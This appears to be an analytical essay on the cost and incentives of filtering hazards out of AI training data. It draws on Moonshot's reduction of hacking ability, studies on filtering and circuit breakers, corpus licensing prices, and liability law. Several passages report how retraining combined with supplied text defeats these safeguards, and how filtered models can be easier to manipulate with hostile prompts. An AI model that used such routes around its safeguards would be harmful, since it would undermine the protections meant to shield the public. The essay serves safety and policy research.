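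The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a rare commercial comparison. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material scattered through its data and to security exercises in the later training. It removed both for the public release but kept the general coding tasks.

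Moonshot tested the effect of the removals in-house by having the model exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The company's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removals reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. They doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but that would hardly deter an attacker with several targets.

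Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, and Maier's account places the removals in the middle and late stages, so they did not test the effect of cleaning a pretraining corpus. The model presumably retained anything about hacking that K3 had learned from its original corpus. General coding skill may also be enough to work out many attacks. If so, Moonshot could not have reduced the hacking score much further without making the model worse at the work customers want from it.

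Moonshot did this voluntarily, and seems to have stopped where the commercial cost would have started to rise. It says it aimed to keep an open-weight model from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. That standard loosens whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Moonshot reports that the rival open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could download that model instead. Moonshot bears the whole cost of its filter, but the filter can prevent little harm while a close substitute is available. A charge on only one of the two companies would have the same weakness.

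Moonshot argues that defenders also benefit from capable open models, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review, and those customers lose something when a model's hacking skill falls. A company that keeps its models on its own servers may be able to avoid some of the lost sales. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such a company could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and let trusted customers consult that knowledge through a separate database. Moonshot can't control access this way with an open-weight model.

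### What filtering cannot do

The database would work because a filtered model can still use dangerous information when someone supplies it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when they could read the relevant summary. A filtered model that can search the web might therefore find the information removed from its training data. The paper points out that the user could have run the search without the model, so the extra danger may be small.

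They could block this route with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone, but no combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

The team also had a language model rewrite the papers on biological threats to include errors, and added the results to the final training mixture. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect the false papers still taught the models enough about it to guess better.

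Filters can also miss harmful data, especially if someone has written it to get past them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. Filtering lost much of its effect when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through. Larger models learn more from each example, so missed documents could matter more for them.

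Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates such mistakes. They reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, let the flagged documents change only that part, and delete it after training. Documents that the filter misses tend to affect the same part, so much of what the model learns from them is deleted too. When they used the method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it slowed the learning of everything else by about 6%. That is far more computing than a lightweight filter needs, but the method might be worth using where labels are poor. A charge on hazardous material would not reward using this method, just as it would not reward adding documents about well-behaved AI.

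Filtering works worst against tendencies such as abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two studies of models trained on data filtered for toxic content, one of them Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts. Both found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than the unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* also tested the models from the other study and found that filtering did not consistently protect against hostile retraining either.

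The team's explanation is that models learn facts and tendencies differently. A precise fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere, much as the image models could still compose unsafe pictures from harmless parts. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. The 4chan experiment also suggested that training on some abusive text can make later tuning work better, so a developer that had to pay for such text might remove it and end up with a model that is harder to make safe.

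### Why some call filtering cheap and others call it costly

The *International AI Safety Report* 2026 calls filtering costly, while Rathi and Radford call it "inexpensive at scale" and *Deep Ignorance* puts it below 1% of training computation. The low estimates cover the computing needed to filter one subject out of mostly English text. *Deep Ignorance* used ready-made expert labels, and Rathi and Radford chose a subject that is easy to recognize.

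Filtering a much larger corpus would still be affordable. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* run, filtering the 9.7 trillion tokens that Reflection AI kept for Beam would take about 51,000 chip-hours, or $100,000 to $150,000. Filtering the 111.0 trillion tokens that the company had before it removed near-duplicates and low-quality text would cost $1.2 million to $1.7 million, so it makes sense to run the safety filter last.

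The size of the classifier makes a bigger difference. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter of the model, and running a classifier takes about two for each of its own parameters. Running the classifier on the entire corpus therefore increases the compute needed by a fraction of about C / (3 × M), where C is the number of parameters in the classifier and M the number in the model. A classifier a hundredth of the model's size adds a third of 1%, and one as large as the model adds a third. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* is therefore useful despite its mistakes, because it lets more than nine documents in ten skip the classifier.

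According to Shilov and colleagues, good labels are too expensive to obtain for a whole corpus, so developers use keyword lists and small classifiers, which miss subtle cases and discard harmless text. Filtering is therefore cheap only if developers accept these errors. The cost of accurate filtering also rises with the number of hazards, since each needs its own definition, labels and tests. Covering other languages adds to the cost, and keyword lists can't be applied directly to images.

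Even so, the cost of labels is unlikely to stop a large developer from removing hazardous material. Labeling a dozen hazards at $200,000 each would cost $2.4 million. Repeated full-size training runs would cost much more, but a developer can do most of its testing on smaller models, as all these researchers did. The low price of a ready-made filter might also count against a developer in court if the question is whether it took reasonable care.

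The loss of useful ability is harder to dismiss. Suppose a developer could filter out dangerous virology for $500,000 and expected to lose no customers. It would filter if doing so cut any charge it faced by more than $500,000. If it also expected to lose $20 million in profit from biotechnology companies, the charge would have to fall by more than $20.5 million. The filter might be the same in both cases, so a regulator couldn't work out the necessary charge from the price of filtering alone.

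## What would a corpus cost if its authors were paid?

Filtering one hazard out of a large corpus might cost a few million dollars, not counting any lost sales. Paying everyone who wrote the text could cost thousands of times as much. Developers have mostly copied this text for free, so a whole corpus has no market price. Estimates vary enormously depending on what the payment is meant to represent.

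### The cost of writing it all again

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives the best-known estimate. For each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, it estimates the replacement cost of the training data, which is what it would cost to pay people to write the data from scratch. Its assumptions are meant to keep the estimate low. Writers produce 30 words a minute, a slowish typing speed that leaves no time to think or look anything up, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost $2.14, an academic paper $11 and a novel $150.

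A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11.25 trillion words. Writing them at 30 words a minute would take 6.25 billion hours, which would cost about $24 billion at $3.85 an hour. The cost rises in proportion to the wage and falls in proportion to the writing speed. Kandpal and Raffel mention that people who label data for AI companies earn from $1 to $50 an hour, so the table uses those wages too.

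| Writing speed | $1 an hour | $3.85 an hour | $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words a minute | $6 billion | $24 billion | $313 billion |
| 10 words a minute | $19 billion | $72 billion | $938 billion |
| 5 words a minute | $38 billion | $144 billion | $1.9 trillion |

Kandpal and Raffel then compare the cost of the data with the cost of training, which covers hardware, energy and, for a few models, staff. In their summary, they put the data at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training. But in the body of the paper, the ratio is 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which is well above that range. DeepSeek-V3 trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so a ratio of 6,000 implies that training cost only about $4 million. The ratio is so high partly because DeepSeek trained cheaply. The dollar cost of the data is more useful than the ratio, because the ratio would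 have been a tenth as high if DeepSeek had spent ten times as much on training with the same text.

For eight of the ten organizations checked, the data would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue, and for three it would have cost more than all of it. Those revenue figures are about two years old, and the leading companies have grown a great deal since.

### Why replacement cost is not a price

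The $24 billion figure greatly underestimates the cost of good writing. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. At that rate, 80 cents a word, the 15-trillion-token corpus would cost $9 trillion.

But the corpus already exists. Copying it costs almost nothing, and an author who licenses a blog post still has it. Most people who wrote on the web did so for other reasons, such as to argue or to sell something, and many would presumably accept a few cents to let a model train on their writing. A novelist who expects the model to compete with her books might refuse $150 and demand far more. Authors' minimum price could therefore be well below the replacement cost for most of the corpus and well above it for some of the best parts.

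A developer would pay at most the value a text adds to the model, given the texts the developer already has, and one more restaurant review adds next to nothing. It would also buy less text if it had to pay. Kandpal and Raffel cite earlier work in which models saw the same text four times with little loss of quality. A developer could then train on 15 trillion tokens while buying only 3.75 trillion, which would cut the $24 billion cost to $6 billion.

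Finding the authors would push the cost back up. Few web pages name their author in a form that software can read, and fewer still include payment details. A thousand-word page would earn its author $2.14, so spending even $2 on finding the author and sending the payment would nearly double the cost. *The German Commons* calls it infeasible to get authors' consent at the scale of the web.

Some people think developers owe nothing, because a model learns from a blog post much as a programmer does, and the programmer doesn't pay the blogger after getting a promotion. Kandpal and Raffel discuss this view. The replacement cost can't settle the argument, since it only measures the labour that went into the text.

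### What developers have paid

AI developers pay some owners of text, and a few of the prices are public. The prices below come from *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025), *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), the trade site Everything-PR (2026), and *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* (Media and the Machine). Most are press reports that the buyer and seller have not both confirmed.

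| Seller and buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services |
| Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| The New York Times and Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | At least $16 million a year |
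| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | Over $10 million at the start, then recurring payments until 2027 |
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 per title |

A 70,000-word novel at $5,000 costs $71 per thousand words, 33 times the replacement cost. At that price, the 15-trillion-token corpus would cost about $800 billion. News Corp's $250 million would buy 117 billion words at Kandpal and Raffel's rate, or more than 200 million newspaper articles, and the company probably doesn't have that many to sell. Reddit's $60 million would buy 28 billion words, and its archive must be many times larger. Edited text therefore seems to sell for more than the replacement cost and forum posts for less, so any single price per word is a poor guide to the cost of a mixed corpus.

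These deals are also unrepresentative. Jia, Oala and colleagues collected 73 public deals for *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) and found no disclosed amount for 57 of them. The other 16 added up to $677.3 million, less than 3% of the $24 billion. Scott Purcell, who co-founded an independent publisher, said in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that publishers treat deals like News Corp's as a baseline when they are outliers.

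These prices also differ from what a competitive market would produce. A few large buyers negotiate privately with a few large sellers, and the buyers may be able to scrape the same text for free. Jia and colleagues note that some deals involve litigation, so part of the price may be for avoiding a lawsuit. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is an even less useful guide because it resolved a legal claim. Licences would probably become more expensive if courts clearly banned scraping, whereas a clear ruling in favour of scraping would leave many sellers with little to sell.

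Recent deals increasingly cover uses other than training. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts two deals in 2023 that let a chatbot draw on current articles or credit them, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, says in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that training is becoming less common in them. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence. Deck's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (2026) reports that the licence pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI product uses and whether it credits them.

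Major publishers and AI developers are still signing licensing deals. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paid the Associated Press that month. On November 30, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported another multi-year agreement. These recent prices may overstate what an archive alone would fetch, because a newspaper can keep charging for each day's news, while a model needs to learn from an old archive only once.

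Paying the owner of a text often doesn't pay its author. Reddit's data contracts were worth $203 million in total (Quartz, 2026), but the volunteers who wrote the posts got none of it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major deals and found that 17 paid only intermediaries. HarperCollins, however, splits its $5,000 equally with the author, and journalists at *Le Monde* get 25% of its AI revenue because their union had the leverage to demand it.

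### Training only on text that is free to use

A developer could avoid most of these payments by using only text whose copyright has expired or whose owner lets anyone reuse it. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built such a corpus from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, computer code and old books. They left out sources whose licence labels they couldn't trust. Cleaning cut the collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, or roughly 460 billion tokens. They then repeated the better sources up to six times to reach 1 trillion tokens.

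They used this to train Comma, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and compared it with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary scraped text. They also trained a second version of Comma with two passes through the data. The average below covers 11 tests, and the other columns show three of them. Qwen3 is slightly larger and had far more training.

| Model | Tokens | Average | Everyday situations | Academic subjects | Writing code |
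|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 62.6 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 76.2 | 34.8 | 19.9 |
| Comma, longer training | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 76.2 | 45.8 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 74.1 | 48.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

On average Comma beats both versions of Llama, but only because two of the 11 tests are about code. Without those two, LLaMA leads the first version of Comma by 59.9 to 58.9, and Llama 2 leads the second by 62.1 to 60.6. Comma does worst at predicting what happens next in an everyday scene and at practical questions about physical objects. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the corpus has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport, which people rarely publish under an open licence.

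The two Llama models date from 2023, and developers have since become better at selecting web text. A fairer test is to train identical small models on different corpora. When Kandpal and colleagues did this, training on their open corpus gave an average score of 40.8, and training on FineWeb, the filtered web corpus, gave 43.7. The open corpus matched FineWeb on science questions but scored more than eight points lower on everyday situations.

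Common Corpus, the public-domain collection that includes old newspapers, is bigger, at about 2 trillion tokens. It scored 37.6 in the same test, though the questions were in English and much of the corpus isn't. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, compared it with the 1,000 largest web domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. A developer could therefore add it to a scraped corpus with little duplication.

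More recent projects fill the gaps with machine-written text. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combined openly licensed text, government documents and synthetic exercises into 211 billion tokens. A small model trained on this mixture did better on average than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, and came close to one trained on DCLM, another leading web corpus. It solved 53% of a set of school maths problems, against 3% or less for models trained on scraped text, but did worse than they did on everyday situations. In a shorter experiment, removing the instructions and worked problems cut the maths score from 47% to 3%. Most of the maths advantage therefore comes from the exercises, which a developer could just as easily add to scraped text.

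*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, takes this further by using language models to turn about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A 600-million-parameter model trained on the result scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on English Wikipedia or educational PDFs. It came within 4.7 points of the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on vastly more text, but fell well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

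It is debatable whether this counts as training with permission. The models that write the exercises have usually learned from scraped text, so the people who wrote that text still contribute without being asked. Kandpal and colleagues left out machine-written text for this reason.

None of these experiments comes near the size of a leading commercial model. Qwen3's score is a rough indication of how much performance a developer might give up by stopping at 2 trillion tokens, although Qwen3 also benefits from newer methods. Open text seems good enough to limit what sellers can charge for science, law and code, but it is a weaker substitute for the conversational, practical text that makes up much of the web.

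### Permission does not remove hazards

Openly licensed documents can still contain hazardous information. Two collections of research papers supply about 31% of the tokens in Comma's main training mixture. The larger collection has about 1.5 million papers on biology and 2.4 million on medicine, with some counted in both. Kandpal and colleagues ran filters for toxic language over many of their other sources but not over these papers. The filters were trained on abusive online comments, so they would have been unlikely to flag dangerous virology anyway.

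Nobody seems to have counted how many of the papers are hazardous, but papers like those used to build the *Deep Ignorance* filter can appear in open-access journals as easily as anywhere else. The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) reported that academic publishers are also selling their archives for training. A virology archive licensed with every author's consent could be much more dangerous than a scraped football forum. Copyright claims could therefore make a corpus more hazardous if they lead developers to replace scraped forums with licensed archives of this kind.

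Permission probably reduces some hazards. A stranger would find it hard to plant a document in a publisher's archive, and a book from 1900 contains few addresses of living people. But the Common Pile includes Wikipedia and public code, which accept contributions from almost anyone.

The two aims also differ greatly in cost. The 9.7 trillion tokens that Reflection AI kept for Beam would cost $15.6 billion at $2.14 per thousand words. That is about 6,000 times the roughly $2.5 million for filtering them and labelling a dozen hazards. If a developer divided that $2.5 million among the authors instead, a novelist would get about two cents a book.

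## In theory, when does making developers pay lead them to clean their data?

In theory, a developer that must pay for harm weighs more than the price of filtering when it decides whether to clean its data. It also considers which customers it would lose, how likely it is to have to pay, and whether something other than filtering would reduce its payments more cheaply. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The $2.5 million that might filter a large corpus is about 20 minutes of that revenue, so if price were the only consideration, almost any charge for harm might lead such a company to clean its data.

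### Charging for harm, or bargaining over it

The idea of charging for harm to outsiders comes from the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*. One of its examples is factory smoke, which dirties a whole town's washing. The factory's owner has little reason to pay for cleaner chimneys, because most of the benefit would go to the neighbours. A better contract between the factory and its customers wouldn't help, since the neighbours aren't party to it. Pigou suggested taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidizing those that help them. If the tax on each extra unit of smoke equals the harm that unit does, the owner has as much reason to cut back as if he suffered the harm himself.

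Another economist, Ronald Coase, argued that people can sometimes solve such problems by bargaining. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, explains this with a steam railway whose sparks set a farmer's crops on fire. Suppose the cheapest solution is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. He plants it if he bears the loss from fires, and the railway pays him to plant it if the railway bears the loss. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the farmer plants clover whichever of them the law makes pay.

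In the example of the web pages that would cost a developer $1 million to remove, outsiders bear $4.6 million of the $5 million in expected harm. The developer would need only $600,000 from them to break even, so both sides could gain from a deal. But the victims don't yet know who they are. Someone whose medical history a model will reveal next year has no reason to approach the developer today. Even if the future victims could find one another, each would prefer to let the others pay, and none could check that the developer had removed the pages. Coase recognized that finding the other side, negotiating and checking compliance can cost more than a bargain is worth. He also warned that government remedies have costs, so it is sometimes better to put up with a harm.

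Where bargaining fails, Wentworth would usually make the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply pay for it. The developer is the obvious candidate because only it can change the corpus. Commenters on the post object that deliberate misuse is different, because a user can avoid it by not doing it, while a manufacturer has to outwit an intelligent opponent. This objection is fair for fake reports or insulting pictures, but weaker for the worst hazards, because a terrorist is unlikely to be deterred by having to pay.

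### Care, activity and the Hand formula

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so courts need a test of what was reasonable. The best-known test comes from an accident in New York harbour in January 1944, when a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. Nearby tugs could have saved it, but the man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak.

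In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. A filter removes only part of a risk, so a court should compare B with the amount by which the filter reduces P × L. For the batch of pages above, B is $1 million and the reduction is $5 million, so a court that knew those figures would find it negligent to leave the pages in.

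The formula only covers precautions that the court considers. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows why this matters by separating the care someone takes from how much of the activity they do. Total expected loss is y × l(x), where x is the level of care, y is the amount of activity and l(x) is the expected loss from each unit of activity. Even careful drivers hit some pedestrians. A driver who is liable only for negligence will drive carefully, but he can ignore those accidents when deciding whether to take a trip, because he doesn't pay for them. Under strict liability he does pay for them, so he also considers whether the trip is worth the risk.

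For a developer, x could be how thoroughly it filters its data and y could be how much people use the model. Under negligence, a developer that filters well enough pays nothing for the remaining harm, so its prices don't include the cost of that harm and people use the model more than they would if prices did. Strict liability adds that cost to the price. Shavell concludes that strict liability works better when the victims are strangers who can't protect themselves, but the proof assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that injurers can pay.

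The same article explains why market pressure does so little to reduce hidden risks. If diners know the average risk of food poisoning at restaurants but can't tell which kitchens are clean, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals. Customers who can't inspect a developer's training data are in much the same position as the diners.

### A small model of the developer's choice

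Let f be how strictly a developer filters. A developer that cares only about its own accounts picks the f that gives the smallest total of:

C(f) + R(f) + P(f) × s × min(L, A)

C is the direct cost of filtering, and R is the profit lost because the model is less useful or comes out later. Together they make up B, the burden as the developer sees it. P is the chance of harm and L is its size, as in Hand's formula. The variable s is the chance that the developer has to pay once harm has happened, which depends on someone tracing the harm to the model and winning in court. A is the value of the firm's assets. The developer pays at most min(L, A), the smaller of L and A, because nobody can collect more than the firm has.

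The numbers in the two cases below are illustrative. In the first, harm is frequent but moderate. An unfiltered model leaks private data or gives dangerous advice 2,000 times a year, doing $100,000 of damage each time. Here P is a number of incidents. The firm can easily afford the damages. A basic filter costs the firm $2 million to run and $1 million in lost profit. A strict filter costs it $3 million to run and $30 million in lost profit.

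| Filter | C + R | Yearly harm | Developer's total if s is 100% | If s is 10% | If s is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 million | $200 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| Basic | $3 million | $100 million | $103 million | $13 million | $5 million |
| Strict | $33 million | $50 million | $83 million | $38 million | $34 million |

A developer that always had to pay would choose the strict filter. With a 10% chance of paying, it would choose the basic filter, and with a 2% chance it wouldn't filter at all. The basic filter is cheap, so it becomes worthwhile once the chance of paying, s, passes 3%. The strict filter is expensive and becomes worthwhile only once s passes 60%, which would require most victims to win.

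Higher damages could make up for a low s. If one victim in ten wins, awarding each winner ten times the harm restores the full incentive. Wentworth generally opposes awards above the actual damage because they work like a ban. But Wentworth allows a possible exception for common harms that few people sue over.

### A catastrophe larger than the firm

The second case is a rare disaster. As in the earlier example, a virology filter costs the developer $500,000 plus $20 million in lost profit from biotechnology companies. Without the filter, the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The filter halves that chance, preventing $50 million of expected harm for $20.5 million, so Hand's formula clearly favours using it.

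It is hard to say how much a leading developer could pay. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, reports that at the end of June Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. But Anthropic's profits are unsteady, with Rijo reporting an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo also reports that Anthropic has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing. If the company failed, some of its computing suppliers might compete with victims for its money. Suppose victims could collect $100 billion.

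The developer then treats a $1 trillion disaster as a $100 billion one, and would treat a $10 trillion disaster the same way. Halving the risk saves it 0.00005 × $100 billion, or $5 million, so it leaves the virology in even if it is certain to lose in court. The filter would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $410 billion in assets. For a firm with $1 billion in assets, the filter saves $50,000, so the firm wouldn't spend the $500,000 on it even if no customer minded.

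A firm that can't pay the damages it might owe is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Being judgment-proof is different from escaping a lawsuit, though *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) points out that earlier writers used the same terms for both. Multiplying the damages helps when s is low, but it doesn't change the incentives of a firm that already stands to lose everything. For such firms, *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) suggests punitive damages for near misses, so that the firm pays before a disaster, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring firms to hold more assets or buy insurance.

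Liability may add less than the full $5 million to a developer's incentive to filter. A developer blamed for an epidemic would probably lose most of its customers even without a lawsuit. If losing them would wipe out $60 billion of the $100 billion, the developer already has a $3 million incentive, and liability adds only $2 million.

### Rivals, and research that everyone can use

In the second case, the larger developer doesn't clean its data because of the $20 million in lost profit. Without that loss, it would spend $500,000 to save $5 million, and would do so for any s above 10%.

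Much of that $20 million might go to a rival that doesn't filter. Suppose $18 million would, and the other $2 million comes from customers who would stop buying altogether. The problem remains even if an identical rival faces the same liability. If the rival filters, a developer that doesn't filter wins $18 million of the rival's business. Compared with not filtering, filtering therefore still costs $20.5 million and saves $5 million. Each company does better by not filtering, whatever the other does. Yet both would gain if both filtered, since each would then give up $2.5 million to save $5 million. A binding rule could get both to filter, even though liability of this size could not.

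This also affects what a court should count as the burden in Hand's formula. The $18 million is a loss to the developer but not to society, because the rival earns it. On these figures the burden is nearer $2.5 million than $20.5 million, ignoring what the remaining customers lose from using a less capable model. The harm can move to the rival too, as it could with Moonshot's hacking filter. When it does, the careful developer reduces its own expected payments without making anyone much safer.

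Competition also makes delay expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $1.3 billion a week. If releasing a model a week late cost it 1% of a week's revenue, it would lose $13 million in sales, several times the cost of the filtering. Weil notes that a race in which the winner takes most of the market may distort developers' choices in ways that charging for harm doesn't fully correct.

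Liability also does little to encourage research into better filters. Pigou called scientific research the most important example of work whose benefits go largely to other people, and Weil makes the same argument about AI safety research, since one company can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Suppose a better classifier would cost $30 million to develop and save each of ten developers $5 million. The group would gain $20 million, but no developer would pay for it alone. The inventor could charge the others only if it could keep them from copying the method.

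A negligence rule gives a developer little reason to fund such research, because courts rarely ask whether a company did enough of it. Shavell observes that companies tend to neglect anything courts leave out of the standard of care, and he mentions safety research in particular. A developer might even hesitate to publish a cheap filter, since courts could then expect it to use the filter on every model. But a developer that already uses the filter might want courts to make its competitors use it too.

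### Why a cheap precaution might still be left undone

In this model, developers need only a weak incentive to take a cheap precaution. Concern for their reputation may be enough, as it seems to be for the large developers that already scan for images of child abuse, and in that case a charge adds little.

But the incentive can still be too weak to make a developer filter its data. If almost nobody can trace a harm to the training data, s is close to zero, and even a $500,000 filter that loses no customers isn't worth using. The developer also has to know that the hazard is in the corpus and that a cheap filter would work, and finding out may take expensive experiments. Even then, a net saving of $1 million is only about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, so its managers could easily decide that their engineers should work on something else.

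Searching the corpus can also create a legal risk. A developer that finds dangerous pages and keeps them has produced evidence against itself and can no longer say it didn't know. This gives developers a reason not to look, unless courts treat the failure to look as careless. Developers also risk the kind of bad publicity that Amazon got for reporting what it found.

### When later safeguards replace filtering

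A developer can also reduce its expected payments without changing its training data. In the example of frequent harms with a 10% chance of paying, suppose screening the model's answers costs $3 million a year and stops 80% of the harm, and the basic filter would halve whatever harm remains.

| Choice | Cost | Remaining harm | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic filter | $3 million | $100 million | $13 million |
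| Screening | $3 million | $40 million | $7 million |
| Both | $6 million | $20 million | $8 million |

The developer uses screening but not the data filter. With screening in place, the filter would prevent another $20 million of harm, but it costs $3 million and would save the developer only $2 million. Society would be better off with both. The developer would add the filter if s rose above 15%.

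This isn't always a bad result. If later safeguards stop the same harm for less money, insisting on cleaner data would be wasteful. The developer could also limit access. In the virology case, suppose it could halve the risk this way too, by spending $3 million a year on staff to check who its biotechnology customers are. It would save $5 million in expected payments and keep those customers, so it would have no reason to filter.

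Open-weight developers can rely less on these alternatives, so liability should affect their choice of data more than it affects other developers' choices. But some of them are small enough to be judgment-proof, and harm may be hard to trace to them through a copy that someone else has altered. In the model, filtering matters most for these developers, but A and s may both be low.

### Strict liability and negligence when the corpus is hidden

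Strict liability lets the developer choose among filtering, screening and limiting access. The court has to decide whether the model caused the harm and how large it was, but doesn't need to know what was in the training data. Under negligence, the court also has to decide what a careful developer would have done. For a claim about filtering, that means knowing what the data contained, what a filter would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented.

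If victims have to prove carelessness but can't see the training data, a negligence rule gives the developer almost no reason to filter it. The court might instead judge the developer by what is visible, such as refusal training and published safety tests, and the developer could meet that standard without cleaning its data. Wentworth describes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits while neglecting basics like washing their hands.

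Negligence can work better than strict liability when the court can see the corpus and the firm can't pay for the whole harm. Under strict liability, the virology filter saves the developer $5 million, because the developer is still liable for the half of the risk that remains. Under negligence, a developer that filters owes nothing, while one that doesn't faces an expected payment of 0.0001 × $100 billion, so the filter saves $10 million. If filtering cost $8 million in total, the developer would do it under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell proves more generally that under negligence, some firms will take the right amount of care even though their assets are smaller than the harm they could do.

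That advantage shrinks if a careless developer has to pay only for the harm that filtering would have prevented, because the saving then returns to $5 million. This could matter a great deal in practice, because the unsafe training images in the experiment with image models accounted for only about a fifth of the unsafe outputs.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* adds that Shavell's ranking depends on treating care as effort. If care costs money instead, strict liability produces more care than negligence, probably because a firm heading for bankruptcy would lose the money anyway, so precautions cost it less. This effect is tiny when the chance of bankruptcy is 1 in 10,000, but it could matter more for a small developer already close to failing.

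### A formal model of AI errors

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies who should pay when an expert, such as a doctor, follows mistaken advice from an AI system and harms a client. The expert chooses between a safe course and a risky one. The AI's advice is correct when the AI is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it is unreliable. The developer can spend money to make the AI more reliable, for example by improving its dataset, but customers can't observe this spending. The expert can pay to check the advice, which catches some of the errors.

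If only the expert is liable, the developer spends nothing on reliability, because customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see and the developer doesn't pay for the mistakes. If customers could see how reliable the AI was, experts who had to pay for mistakes would pay more for a better system, and the developer would invest the right amount in reliability.

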